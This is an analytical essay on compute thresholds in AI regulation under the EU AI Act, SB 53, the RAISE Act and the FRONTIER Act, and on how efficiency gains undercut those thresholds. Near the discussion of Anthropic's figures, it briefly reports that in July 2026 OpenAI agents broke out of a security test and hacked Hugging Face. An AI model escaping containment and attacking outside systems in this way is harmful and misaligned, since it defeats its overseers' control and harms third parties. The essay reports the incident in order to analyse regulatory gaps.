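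This threshold is relative, so it rises with the compute used to train the original model. If a model was trained with 10^27 operations, another company could use 3.3×10^26 operations to modify it without reaching the threshold. That is 33 times the compute at which the Act presumes that a new model has high-impact capabilities. The Commission treats the one-third figure as a presumption in a case-by-case assessment, so it could still decide that a smaller change was significant. The rule does not apply to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that a developer's own later versions count as the same model, however much compute they take.

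### Fixed number, moving definition

The threshold of 10^25 operations is absolute, but the definition of high-impact capabilities is relative. Heim and Koessler read "the most advanced" models as those at the frontier at any given time, because legislators who meant the models of 2024 would have said so. (The British government, by contrast, referred to "today's most advanced models" when it defined frontier AI for its 2023 safety summit.)

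The two parts of the text can disagree. Suppose that in 2028 the best models have each taken 10^27 operations:

| Invented model in 2028 | Training compute | Abilities | Above 10^25? | Meets the definition in Article 3(64)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New flagship | 10^27 | Equal to the best | Yes | Yes |
| Office assistant | 2×10^25 | Far behind the best | Yes | No |
| Small, very efficient model | 5×10^24 | Equal to the best | No | Yes |

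The office assistant is in the stricter class unless its provider persuades the Commission otherwise, and the provider may struggle to show that a mediocre model is an exceptional case. Such cases could become common. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that by the end of 2028, 165 models would have passed 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute, and 81 would have passed 10^26. The small model is legally in the class from the start, and its provider must notify the Commission. But the provider has to compare the model with its competitors' best models to know that it belongs there, and if the provider doesn't notify the Commission, somebody else has to notice that the model qualifies.

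Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, so that it reflects "the state of the art". The Commission can raise or lower it through a delegated act, a rule that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months. The article mentions two developments to consider, algorithmic improvements and better hardware efficiency. Heim and Koessler point out that these affect the threshold differently. Better algorithms make a model trained with 10^25 operations more capable, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Cheaper computing lets more companies reach 10^25 operations without making their models more dangerous, so it is at most a reason to raise the threshold.

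Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says the American threshold of 10^26 should rise so that it affects only a few frontier systems. The words "most advanced" in the EU's definition support the same approach. But a model that can help someone make a weapon does not become safer when a better model appears, just as a 7,000 MTOPS computer was still useful for weapons design after the US government stopped controlling it. The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk is about harm, which is a reason not to exempt older models automatically. The Act does not specify which consideration should prevail, so the Commission has to decide.

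The Commission does not seem to have changed the threshold yet. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), from October, still gives the EU threshold as 10^25. The Parliament and the member states amended the Act in May 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service summary updated in October 2026, links the amendments to missing technical standards and delays in setting up national governance.

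The Commission gained the power to investigate and fine model providers on 2 August 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Later that month it asked companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures. In October, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (Arab48, 2026) reported that officials were reviewing answers from more than 30 companies. The article did not mention any designation or attempt at rebuttal.

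## How training compute and capability came apart

Legislators chose compute thresholds because the models trained with the most compute had also been the most capable. OpenAI's models had followed that pattern for years. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each GPT generation took roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before, so GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations of pretraining to continue the trend. But by outside estimates, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5 from six months earlier.

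GPT-5 was still much more capable than GPT-4.5. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, on which GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models had been gaining about 0.55 a year, so OpenAI made roughly a year's progress in six months with a smaller training run.

The research group Epoch AI attributes GPT-5's lower training compute, compared with GPT-4.5, to OpenAI's decision to concentrate on the stages of training after pretraining. Epoch's estimate counts only the final training run. With the experiments that led up to that run included, GPT-5's total would probably have been higher than GPT-4.5's. OpenAI's compute budget was therefore growing while the figure that laws use fell.

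### Better algorithms

Algorithmic efficiency improves when researchers find ways to train models with less computation. One example is the mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of a model's weights to process each word, so a very large model needs far fewer operations. Such improvements do not increase the training compute counted under a legal definition, and usually reduce it.

Researchers do need compute to find them, but a legal total counts the compute used to train one model and generally leaves out earlier experiments. According to press reports that Epoch AI summarises, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, and the company's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion that year to about $9 billion in 2025.

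Ho and colleagues estimated how fast efficiency improves. They assumed that

C = k × log F + b

where C is a model's capability on their scale, F is its training compute, log is the natural logarithm, k measures how much capability extra compute buys, and b covers everything else, which they treat as the quality of the algorithms. To find k they needed models of different sizes that somebody had built by the same recipe. They found three such families, all from Meta's Llama series, with an average k of 0.168. They could then work out b for each leading model, and it rose by 0.297 a year.

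A developer who kept last year's algorithms would have to multiply training compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, to make the same gain, so the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The least certain part of this estimate is k, because each Llama family has only four models. Separately, the families imply yearly falls of about fourfold, fivefold and twentyfold, and the full range of uncertainty runs from no fall to a fiftyfold one.

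### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

From 2024, developers used reinforcement learning on a much larger scale. They trained models on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as maths questions or programs that must pass tests, and the models learned to work through a problem in writing before answering. The first well-known example of these "reasoning models" was OpenAI's o1.

Figures Anthropic published in December 2026 show how much this stage added. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, was arguing against an OpenAI proposal to limit models' loss at the end of pretraining. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss (0.904, 0.904 and 0.902) but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, and scored 130, 133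 and 140.

Since the pretrained parts were about equally good, the gains must have come after pretraining. The blogger thezvi drew the same conclusion in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* from OpenAI's loss figures, which barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The timing also fits, since according to Epoch AI, the best score on its capability index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before.

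Reinforcement learning counts towards most legal totals of training compute, including those in the EU's recital and the 2025 export rule, and California's SB 53 includes it by name. A law that counted only pretraining, as Heim and Koessler preferred in 2024, would miss most of what distinguishes o3 from GPT-4o.

Counting the compute used after pretraining has not been enough to make legal totals track capability, because this stage has improved models with relatively little compute. In the blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow explains that most leading models were smaller than GPT-4 because researchers had found better performance for far less money in other parts of training. If a developer pretrains a model with 3×10^25 operations and adds 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the legal total rises by a third, to 4×10^25. That is still below the American threshold,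 but the model may have improved by a whole generation.

It can also be unclear which compute counts as training. Much of the work in reinforcement learning consists of running the model to produce attempts, which a developer might call inference and leave out. A statute that uses only the word "training" leaves room for this argument, but the EU's wording is probably broad enough to prevent it, since the only purpose of the attempts is to improve the model.

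### More compute at the time of use

A reasoning model usually does better when the user or developer lets it write a longer chain of reasoning, or has it try a problem many times and keeps the best answer. Neither method changes the model's weights or its training compute.

By the export rule's simple counting method, a model with a trillion weights needs about 2×10^12 operations to produce one word, so a 500-word reply takes 10^15. If the model first writes 100,000 words of reasoning, the reply takes 2×10^17 operations, or 200 times as many. A billion such replies would take 2×10^26 operations, twice the American threshold for training.

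Laws based on training compute exclude the operations a model uses to reason after training, and the customer often chooses the amount of reasoning once the model is on sale. The 2022 and 2023 chip tests had a similar gap because they did not measure memory speed.

Ho and colleagues scored GPT-5 at its "high" reasoning setting, and the same model would score lower on their scale with less reasoning. A model's capability score therefore varies with its reasoning setting, even though its training compute stays the same. Some of the improvement that their equation counts as better algorithms comes from compute used after training to generate each answer.

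### Distillation

When a developer distils a model, most of the compute behind its capability goes into training the stronger model, the teacher, and very little of that compute is counted in the smaller model's total. Companies have a commercial reason to distil models, because large ones are expensive to run. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* reports that in late 2024 Anthropic charged $75 per million units of output from its largest model, Claude 3 Opus, and $15 from the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also cites a report by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic had finished a larger model, Claude 3.5 Opus, and kept it in-house to generate training data for Sonnet and help grade its answers.

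Compute totals partly account for distillation. The EU's total includes the compute used to generate the model's training data, and the 2025 export rule sometimes also added the compute used to train the teacher model. Both rules work best when one company owns both models and knows how much compute each used.

Rules that count a teacher model's compute towards its student's total work badly when the teacher belongs to a competitor. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes companies that use networks of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers in bulk and train their own models on them. It names the Chinese developer Zhipu, which it says distilled the hacking abilities of leading American models. A company doing this cannot know how much compute went into the teacher and has a strong incentive not to report using one. Anthropic sells the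 model being copied and so has a commercial interest in these claims, but they are plausible because the method needs only ordinary customer access and has obvious benefits for the copier. Early evidence suggests that Anthropic's new defences have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent.

Capability also spreads without fraud. According to Epoch AI, by 2025 open models that run on a personal computer were catching up with the abilities of the best models in less than a year. Distillation and better algorithms probably both contribute. A threshold that covers only giant training runs will not apply to models this small.

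### A threshold aimed at a fixed danger must fall

Suppose that in late 2023 a developer needed 10^26 operations to build a model with some dangerous ability. (Nobody had trained a model that large, so the drafters of the executive order were guessing.) If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, a developer three years later needs 10^26 / 6^3, or about 5×10^23. The result depends heavily on the rate:

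| Estimate from Ho and colleagues | Yearly fall | Operations needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1× (no fall) | 10^26 |
| Based on the Llama 2 family | 4× | 1.6×10^24 |
| Central | 6× | 4.6×10^23 |
| Most efficient models of each period | 9× | 1.4×10^23 |
| Based on the Llama 3.1 family | 20× | 1.3×10^22 |
| Highest | 50× | 8×10^20 |

On the central estimate, a training-compute threshold would have to be below 5 × 10^23 operations to cover the dangerous model in late 2026, and below 10^23 a year later. The European Commission begins to treat a model as general-purpose at 10^23 operations.

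The true fall in the compute required is probably smaller for a developer with a modest budget, because many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which the mixture-of-experts design makes training 4 times as efficient at 10^25 operations but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20. Ho and colleagues measured progress mostly among large models and had too little data to check whether the gains carry over to small ones, so a developer starting with 5×10^23 operations cannot count on getting all of those gains.

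However, Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from the calculation because the compute used to train other models would distort it, so anyone able to copy a stronger model needs less compute than the table shows. The scale measures average performance on tests, many of them in mathematics and reasoning, so the compute needed for a specific dangerous capability, such as hacking, could fall faster or more slowly than the average.

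The estimates vary too widely for a statute to include a reliable formula for lowering the threshold. But only the lowest estimate would leave the threshold at 10^26. Even at the cautious rate of fourfold a year, training a model that needed 10^26 operations in late 2023 would take 1/64 as many in late 2026.

### A threshold aimed at a few leading models must rise

Growing training budgets, by contrast, are a reason to raise compute thresholds. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report from September 2025, projected that on current trends the largest models of 2030 would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and take 1,000 times the compute of the largest models at the time of the report, which is growth of about fourfold a year. A threshold would have to rise at the same rate to remain the same fraction of the compute used in the largest training run.

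In the table, both kinds of threshold start at 10^26, then one falls sixfold each year while the other rises fourfold.

| Years after adoption | To keep covering the same capability | To keep the same distance from the largest run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7×10^25 | 4×10^26 |
| 2 | 2.8×10^24 | 1.6×10^27 |
| 3 | 4.6×10^23 | 6.4×10^27 |

After three years, the two thresholds differ by a factor of nearly 14,000. A legislature that hasn't decided which purpose its threshold serves can't solve this by choosing a value in between. This is because a threshold that stays at 10^26 covers more and more large models that nobody finds alarming, while missing efficient models with the ability that prompted the law.

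The officials who set the supercomputer thresholds faced a milder version of this problem, because the computing power a nuclear simulation needed did not fall by a factor of six each year.

### Counting the models

GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, appears to have been the first public model above 10^26, and outside estimates of its training compute are several times that figure. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025.

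Most of these figures are estimates, because developers seldom publish their totals. Epoch AI looked for models that scored at least as well on tests as the weakest model known to have been trained with more than 10^25 operations, and checked two Chinese leaderboards for others it might have missed. It then estimated the training compute of each candidate, sometimes with little information from the developer. This search made sense while capability and training compute rose together. It works less well now, because a very efficiently trained model can score as well as one trained with much more compute.

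Two forecasts from 2025 tried to project the counts:

| Forecast | Method | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2025 | Growth in investment, and how developers divide their compute among models | | 10 by 2026, over 200 by 2030 |
| Kumar and Manning, 2025 | The same, for several scenarios, using Epoch AI's data on past models | 165 by the end of 2028 (90 per cent range 103 to 306) | 81 by the end of 2028 (45 to 148) |

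Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) includes an interactive tool that lets readers change the assumptions behind its projection. Kumar and Manning also tested a relative threshold, which covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. It captured 14 to 16 models each year, while the number of new models captured by each absolute threshold grew every year. This is good evidence for a relative definition if lawmakers want to supervise a small leading group, although a company would need to know its competitors' training compute to apply it.

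The forecasts for 2026 are hard to check because there is no public list of training compute totals. Both assume that companies put much of any increase in compute spending into larger training runs, but in 2025 OpenAI spent more and released a smaller model. Epoch AI saw this as a pause and expected GPT-6 to take more compute than GPT-4.5, once OpenAI had learned to use that much compute after pretraining. Pretraining has improved again, starting with GPT-5.3, but such gains can come from better methods as well as larger runs. The most important figures released since the forecasts suggest that outsiders' estimates were too high.

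### Anthropic's figures

On 4 December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same that day and added that people generally overestimated the compute used for Claude. Many of the models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations used far fewer, and some had advanced the state of the art when they came out, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

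Any law that uses a 10^26 threshold can therefore leave out highly capable models. SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so most of that year's Claude models are not frontier models in California, even though some were among the best in the world. In the findings at the start of the act, the California Legislature's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models)* (2025) warned that models "behind the frontier" might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. Legislators had foreseen trouble from weaker models below the threshold, but within about a year some of the strongest models were below it too.

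The export control entry for model weights, 4E091, has the same gap, so even if the government began to enforce it, Anthropic could still send the weights of most of its 2026 models abroad without a licence.

McCandlish also argued that relying on the compute threshold alone had left a serious incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, says the state found that the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The hack may have missed that threshold for reasons other than compute, because the duty to report applies only to frontier models and only to critical safety incidents. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier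 Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes such incidents largely in terms of severe outcomes, such as a loss of control that leads to death or injury. If the hack fell outside that definition, a lower compute threshold would not have made it reportable.

Anthropic had supported SB 53 and called its threshold of 10^26 operations a starting point. Since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to newly cover more of Anthropic's models than of most competitors', because the company believes it trains more efficiently, though it cannot see their figures. That belief is favorable to Anthropic, but the proposal would still add to its own duties.

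If progress is sixfold a year, lowering the threshold tenfold makes up for about 15 months of it. A threshold of 10^25 in early 2025 would therefore have been roughly equivalent to 10^26 in late 2023, and by June 2026 the proposal was already more than a year out of date. It would cover many of the models that the current threshold misses, but it would soon need lowering again.

### Compute as a first filter

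The best reply to these objections is that compute only has to be a rough measure of danger, because Heim and Koessler wanted it to pick out a small number of models for testing. More compute also still improves a model when everything else is equal. The blogger tmychow used eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months, to predict how much better than GPT-4 a model with ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute should be. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as predicted. It disappointed people because others had reached the same scores with less compute.

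Training compute is a fairly good guide to capability when comparing models from one developer in one year, but a much weaker one when comparing models from different years. A compute threshold is therefore suitable as a filter if it is updated often, but not if it stays unchanged in a statute for a decade.

If the threshold is too low, developers of harmless models lose a little time, but if it is too high, a dangerous model can escape examination entirely. The argument for using the threshold as a first filter therefore also supports setting it low, and Anthropic's disclosure is hard to reconcile with keeping the American threshold at 10^26. A lower threshold would mean more models to look at, which a well-staffed agency could probably manage.

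Others think compute is still the right thing to watch but that laws count the wrong part of it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, starts from an estimate by the independent evaluator METR that AI caused 80 per cent of the speed-up in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers get more done will also buy them more compute for experiments, and that allowing for this brings the share due to AI below half. In the post's model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling research labour alone makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, while doubling both labour and compute makes it twice as fast. Tadepalli concludes that regulators should restrict research compute. That compute belongs to a company and not to any one AI model, so a law about it would need a different definition.

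McCandlish likewise called compute an important foundation of AI research and asked regulators to consider capabilities and the speed of research as well. To adjust a compute threshold, officials need to know how much compute was used to train models just below it, but laws that collect information only above the threshold do not provide this. Companies normally keep these figures secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish said that publishing Anthropic's would have some downside for the company. California learned from Anthropic's voluntary disclosure that most of the year's Claude models were below the state's threshold.

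## Frontier AI statutes and who may change their definitions

Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below the 10^26 threshold in SB 53, and only the California legislature can lower it. New York, Illinois, South Korea and several federal bills use the same threshold, but their definitions differ in what counts towards it and who may change it.

### The state laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The state code, as published by Counsel Stack, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model.

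A separate definition of "frontier developer" matters to companies that build on other people's models. If a software company downloads a model that somebody else trained with 2×10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with another 10^22, the new model is arguably a frontier model, because the count includes the original run. But the company is not a frontier developer, because it did not use 10^26 operations itself and never intended to. Because intended computing power also counts, a company that plans a run of 2×10^26 operations becomes a frontier developer on the day it starts the run, months before it passes the threshold.

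The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #57*. That version covered any AI model that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. It also covered any model distilled from such a model, if training the smaller one cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after agreeing on changes with the legislature, which passed them in March 2026. The amendments dropped the cost conditions and the coverage of distilled models, leaving a definition much like California's. The New York duties begin in January 2027, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

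The invented models below show what the amendments changed. The costs use Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations.

| Invented model | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| General model, 1.2×10^26 operations, $84 million | Not covered | Covered |
| General model, 2×10^26 operations, $140 million | Covered | Covered |
| Small general model distilled from the $140 million one, 10^25 operations, $7 million | Covered | Not covered |
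| Model trained only on DNA, 2×10^26 operations, $140 million | Covered | Not covered |
| Very efficient general model, equal to the best, 5×10^25 operations, $35 million | Not covered | Not covered |

The distillation clause had weaknesses. A company that copied a competitor's model might not know whether the original had passed 10^26 operations. If computing prices halved, the small model in the table would cost $3.5 million and fall outside the clause. Even so, the amendments removed the only provision in a state frontier law aimed at a known way around the threshold. In return, companies got nearly the same definition in both states.

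SB 53 does not cover the DNA model because the law applies only to foundation models, which must be trained on broad data. The 2023 executive order set a separate, much lower threshold for biological models. SB 53 has no such threshold, although it lists helping someone make a biological weapon among the catastrophic risks.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which adds yearly independent audits from 2028. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as the states with frontier laws in October 2026, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) credits California's SB 53 with inspiring the other two. When states copy a definition, companies don't have to count the same training run in three ways, but any outdated number in the definition then applies in all three states.

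South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, imposes safety duties on developers of AI systems above a training-compute threshold. The National Assembly left the figure to a presidential decree, so the government can change it without a new statute. The decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and adds conditions about how advanced and how risky the system is.

### The federal bills

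U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* on 4 June 2026. The draft uses the 10^26 threshold and counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward it. Unlike the state laws, it limits even the basic category of frontier developer to those with revenue of more than $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

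The draft also defines "artificial intelligence model" unusually narrowly, as the set of parameter values that determine a mathematical function. California's definition describes a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. The federal definition includes the weights but not the software around them. This makes it clearer which operations to count, but it leaves out gains from longer reasoning or new tools, which do not change the weights.

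Unlike California's law, the draft does not require a frontier developer to have used 10^26 operations itself. The software company that added 10^22 operations to somebody else's model might be a frontier developer under the draft if it had more than $50 million in revenue. That would depend on whether fine-tuning a frontier model counts as training one.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the sponsors then split up their draft. Its rules for frontier developers became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026).

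The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the threshold, but its drafting is untidy. Compute used for a "substantial modification" counts towards the total, yet the bill defines that phrase as a significant change in how a developer deploys a frontier model, such as releasing its weights, which takes no training compute. The definitions of "frontier model" and "substantial modification" are also circular, since each relies on the other. The clause on changing the threshold refers to "subsection (l) of section 2", although the definitions are numbered. L is the twelfth letter and "frontier model" is the twelfth definition, so a court would work out that the drafters meant that definition.

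Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed an earlier bill in 2025 that also starts from a threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers above the threshold would have to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Those that did not comply could not deploy their models, even by publishing them (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*).

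Members of Congress made three more proposals at the end of 2026. Trahan produced a revised FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act, two Democrats and a Republican, released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to the Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act a day later. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

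These bills attach heavier consequences to meeting the definition. Under SB 53, a developer whose harmless model passes 10^26 operations mostly has to publish documents, whereas the MONITOR Act would require developers of advanced models to get approval before release. Heim and Koessler defended a crude compute threshold because it only selects models for a closer look. That defence is weaker if developers who pass the threshold must wait for a licence.

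The SAFE AI Act draft would also let the federal AI testing centre, CAISI, require companies to keep within limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on the inputs to developing frontier models. Officials would have to choose a measure of growth, and they could set a limit on inputs far more precisely than one on capabilities. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months. At Ho and colleagues' central estimate, the compute needed for a given capability falls about 15-fold in that time, so any compute figure that Congress enacted with the bill could be badly out of date before anyone had to comply with it.

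Some proposals define AI systems by their capabilities instead of counting operations. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in September to ban "artificial superintelligence", which their summary defines partly as systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Better algorithms would not make this definition obsolete, but someone would have to judge when a system met it.

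### Routes for changing the number

| Law or bill | Threshold (operations) | How it can change |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | 10^26, plus a cost condition | A state agency would have set it from 2027 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | A department recommends each year, and the legislature must amend |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 | The government amends the decree |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | 10^26 | The Energy Secretary proposes, and Congress must approve by joint resolution |
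| Great American AI Act draft | 10^26 | Its definitions section gives no official the power |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | 10^26 | A Commerce official may raise it by rule but may not lower it |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The Commission may raise or lower it |

In about a year, California went from proposing to let an official change which AI developers a bill covered to having an agency advise the legislature. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) lists the removal of that power among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. Instead, the state's Department of Technology, whose usual work includes overseeing government IT projects, sends recommendations to the legislature every year.

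Under *California § 22757.14* (Counsel Stack, 2025), the department must consider whether the definition of a frontier model applies to foundation models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". California therefore uses an absolute threshold to target a group of models that changes as the field advances. Anthropic's disclosure shows that the threshold already no longer matches that group.

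The department must also prefer simple definitions that a company can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. Compute meets these criteria better than tests of capability do. Together, the department's instructions favour recommending a lower compute threshold, even though it would also cover many models well behind the frontier.

The first report is due by 1 January 2027, and the department does not seem to have published a draft. If legislators took up a recommendation at once, the amendment would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, or sooner if two-thirds of each house voted to treat it as urgent. The department must also align its recommendations with any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as that suits SB 53's purposes. The closest federal definition is probably the one in the unenforced export control on model weights, which has the same threshold.

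Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Energy Secretary's new definition would have no effect until Congress passed a joint resolution. A joint resolution becomes law in the same way as an ordinary bill, through passage by both houses and either the president's signature or a veto override. The Secretary's proposal would mainly bring the question before Congress.

Under the bill, the old threshold stays if Congress does nothing. Under the 1997 law on fast computers, by contrast, a president's new level took effect after a waiting period unless Congress passed a law to stop it. Congress cannot keep a veto that it exercises by a simple vote, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can overturn an official's decision only by passing a law.

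### A threshold that can only go up

The July version of the FRONTIER Act creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who may "by regulation increase" the compute threshold. At least once every two years, the Under Secretary must decide whether an increase is warranted and publish the reasons. A new threshold takes effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule.

The Under Secretary must choose the threshold that best covers the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leaves out the others. The bill lists factors the Under Secretary would have to consider, including advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency, the cost of training and inflation. Cheaper hardware and inflation can justify raising the threshold, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it, which the Under Secretary could not do.

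Here are three findings that an official might reach at a review:

| Finding | Threshold that fits the aim | What the official may do |
|---|---|---|
| All models below 10^27 operations are harmless | 10^27 | Raise it to 10^27 |
| Some models at 3×10^25 are dangerous, and so are all larger ones | Just below 3×10^25 | Publish a finding that no increase is warranted |
| Some models at 3×10^25 are dangerous, but many above 10^26 are harmless | No single number | Raise it or leave it alone |

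Anthropic's figures make the first finding unlikely. If the most capable models are the dangerous ones, some dangerous models are already below 10^26. In the other two cases, the official can remove harmless models from the law but cannot add dangerous ones, so no change the bill permits would bring those models under it.

An increase might also be hard to undo. Agencies can normally repeal their own rules, so an official who raised the threshold to 10^27 could try to restore 10^26 by repealing the increase. A company that fell between the two thresholds would object that this lowers the threshold, which the bill does not allow. The bill does not settle this, so a cautious official might avoid large increases.

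The bill gives the same official much more power elsewhere. The Under Secretary sets minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks, reviews them every year and may tighten them. The Under Secretary must also revoke the licence of an outside assessor whose methods new technology has made obsolete. The official can therefore update the duties in both directions, but can update the list of companies that owe them in only one direction.

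The best argument for allowing only increases in the threshold is that an increase relieves companies of duties, while a decrease imposes duties on companies that Congress had left alone, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A start-up below 10^26 operations would know that only a new statute could bring it under the law. But an increase also reduces protection for the people the law is meant to protect. Companies just above the threshold would have a strong reason to lobby for an increase, while people worried about efficient models could not seek a decrease without a new statute.

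The July bill would have made the gap worse by restricting the states. It would have stopped them from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting for frontier AI, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. If efficient and dangerous models fell below the federal threshold, California probably could not have covered them with a lower one. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) objected mainly to a similar restriction in the June draft, which it called the best federal framework yet proposed but harmful on balance as written. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three December proposals overrides stronger state laws, so a state could at least set a lower threshold.

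### What a federal agency may redefine

The constitutional objection to giving an agency this kind of power is that Congress may not give away its lawmaking power. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has allowed delegation as long as the statute gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and it has struck down statutes for lacking one only twice, both times in 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) six justices kept this test and three dissented.

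The closest parallel to a movable threshold is a drug case, *Touby v. United States* (1991). Chemists used to evade drug bans by slightly altering a banned molecule, so in 1984 Congress let the Attorney General temporarily add a substance to the list when necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. The Court unanimously upheld that power, although people could go to prison for making a drug that an official had just listed. The FRONTIER Act's instructions to the Under Secretary are at least as specific. A power to lower the threshold under the same instructions would almost certainly be constitutional, so letting the Under Secretary only raise it is a political choice.

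*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute's words mean. It ended 40 years of deference to agencies' interpretations, under which a court had upheld the Department of Energy's definition of small electric motors. But the Court also recognised that Congress can expressly give an agency the power to define a term. Judges then check that the agency stayed within that power and reasoned properly.

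Suppose an agency wants to regulate a model that took 3×10^25 operations to train. If the statute sets an unambiguous threshold of 10^26 and doesn't let the agency change it, the agency must go back to Congress. If the statute covers "the most capable models" without giving anyone the power to define them, a judge will decide whether this model is one, perhaps years later, and will treat the agency's opinion only as advice. Agencies used to have more room to adapt vague wording like this themselves. If the statute covers "frontier models, as the Secretary defines them by regulation", the agency can decide, as long as it can justify the decision.

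The same applies to smaller questions within a fixed threshold, such as whether the compute used to generate a model's answers during reinforcement learning counts as training compute. The FRONTIER Act does not expressly authorize the Under Secretary to decide what counts as an operation used in training.

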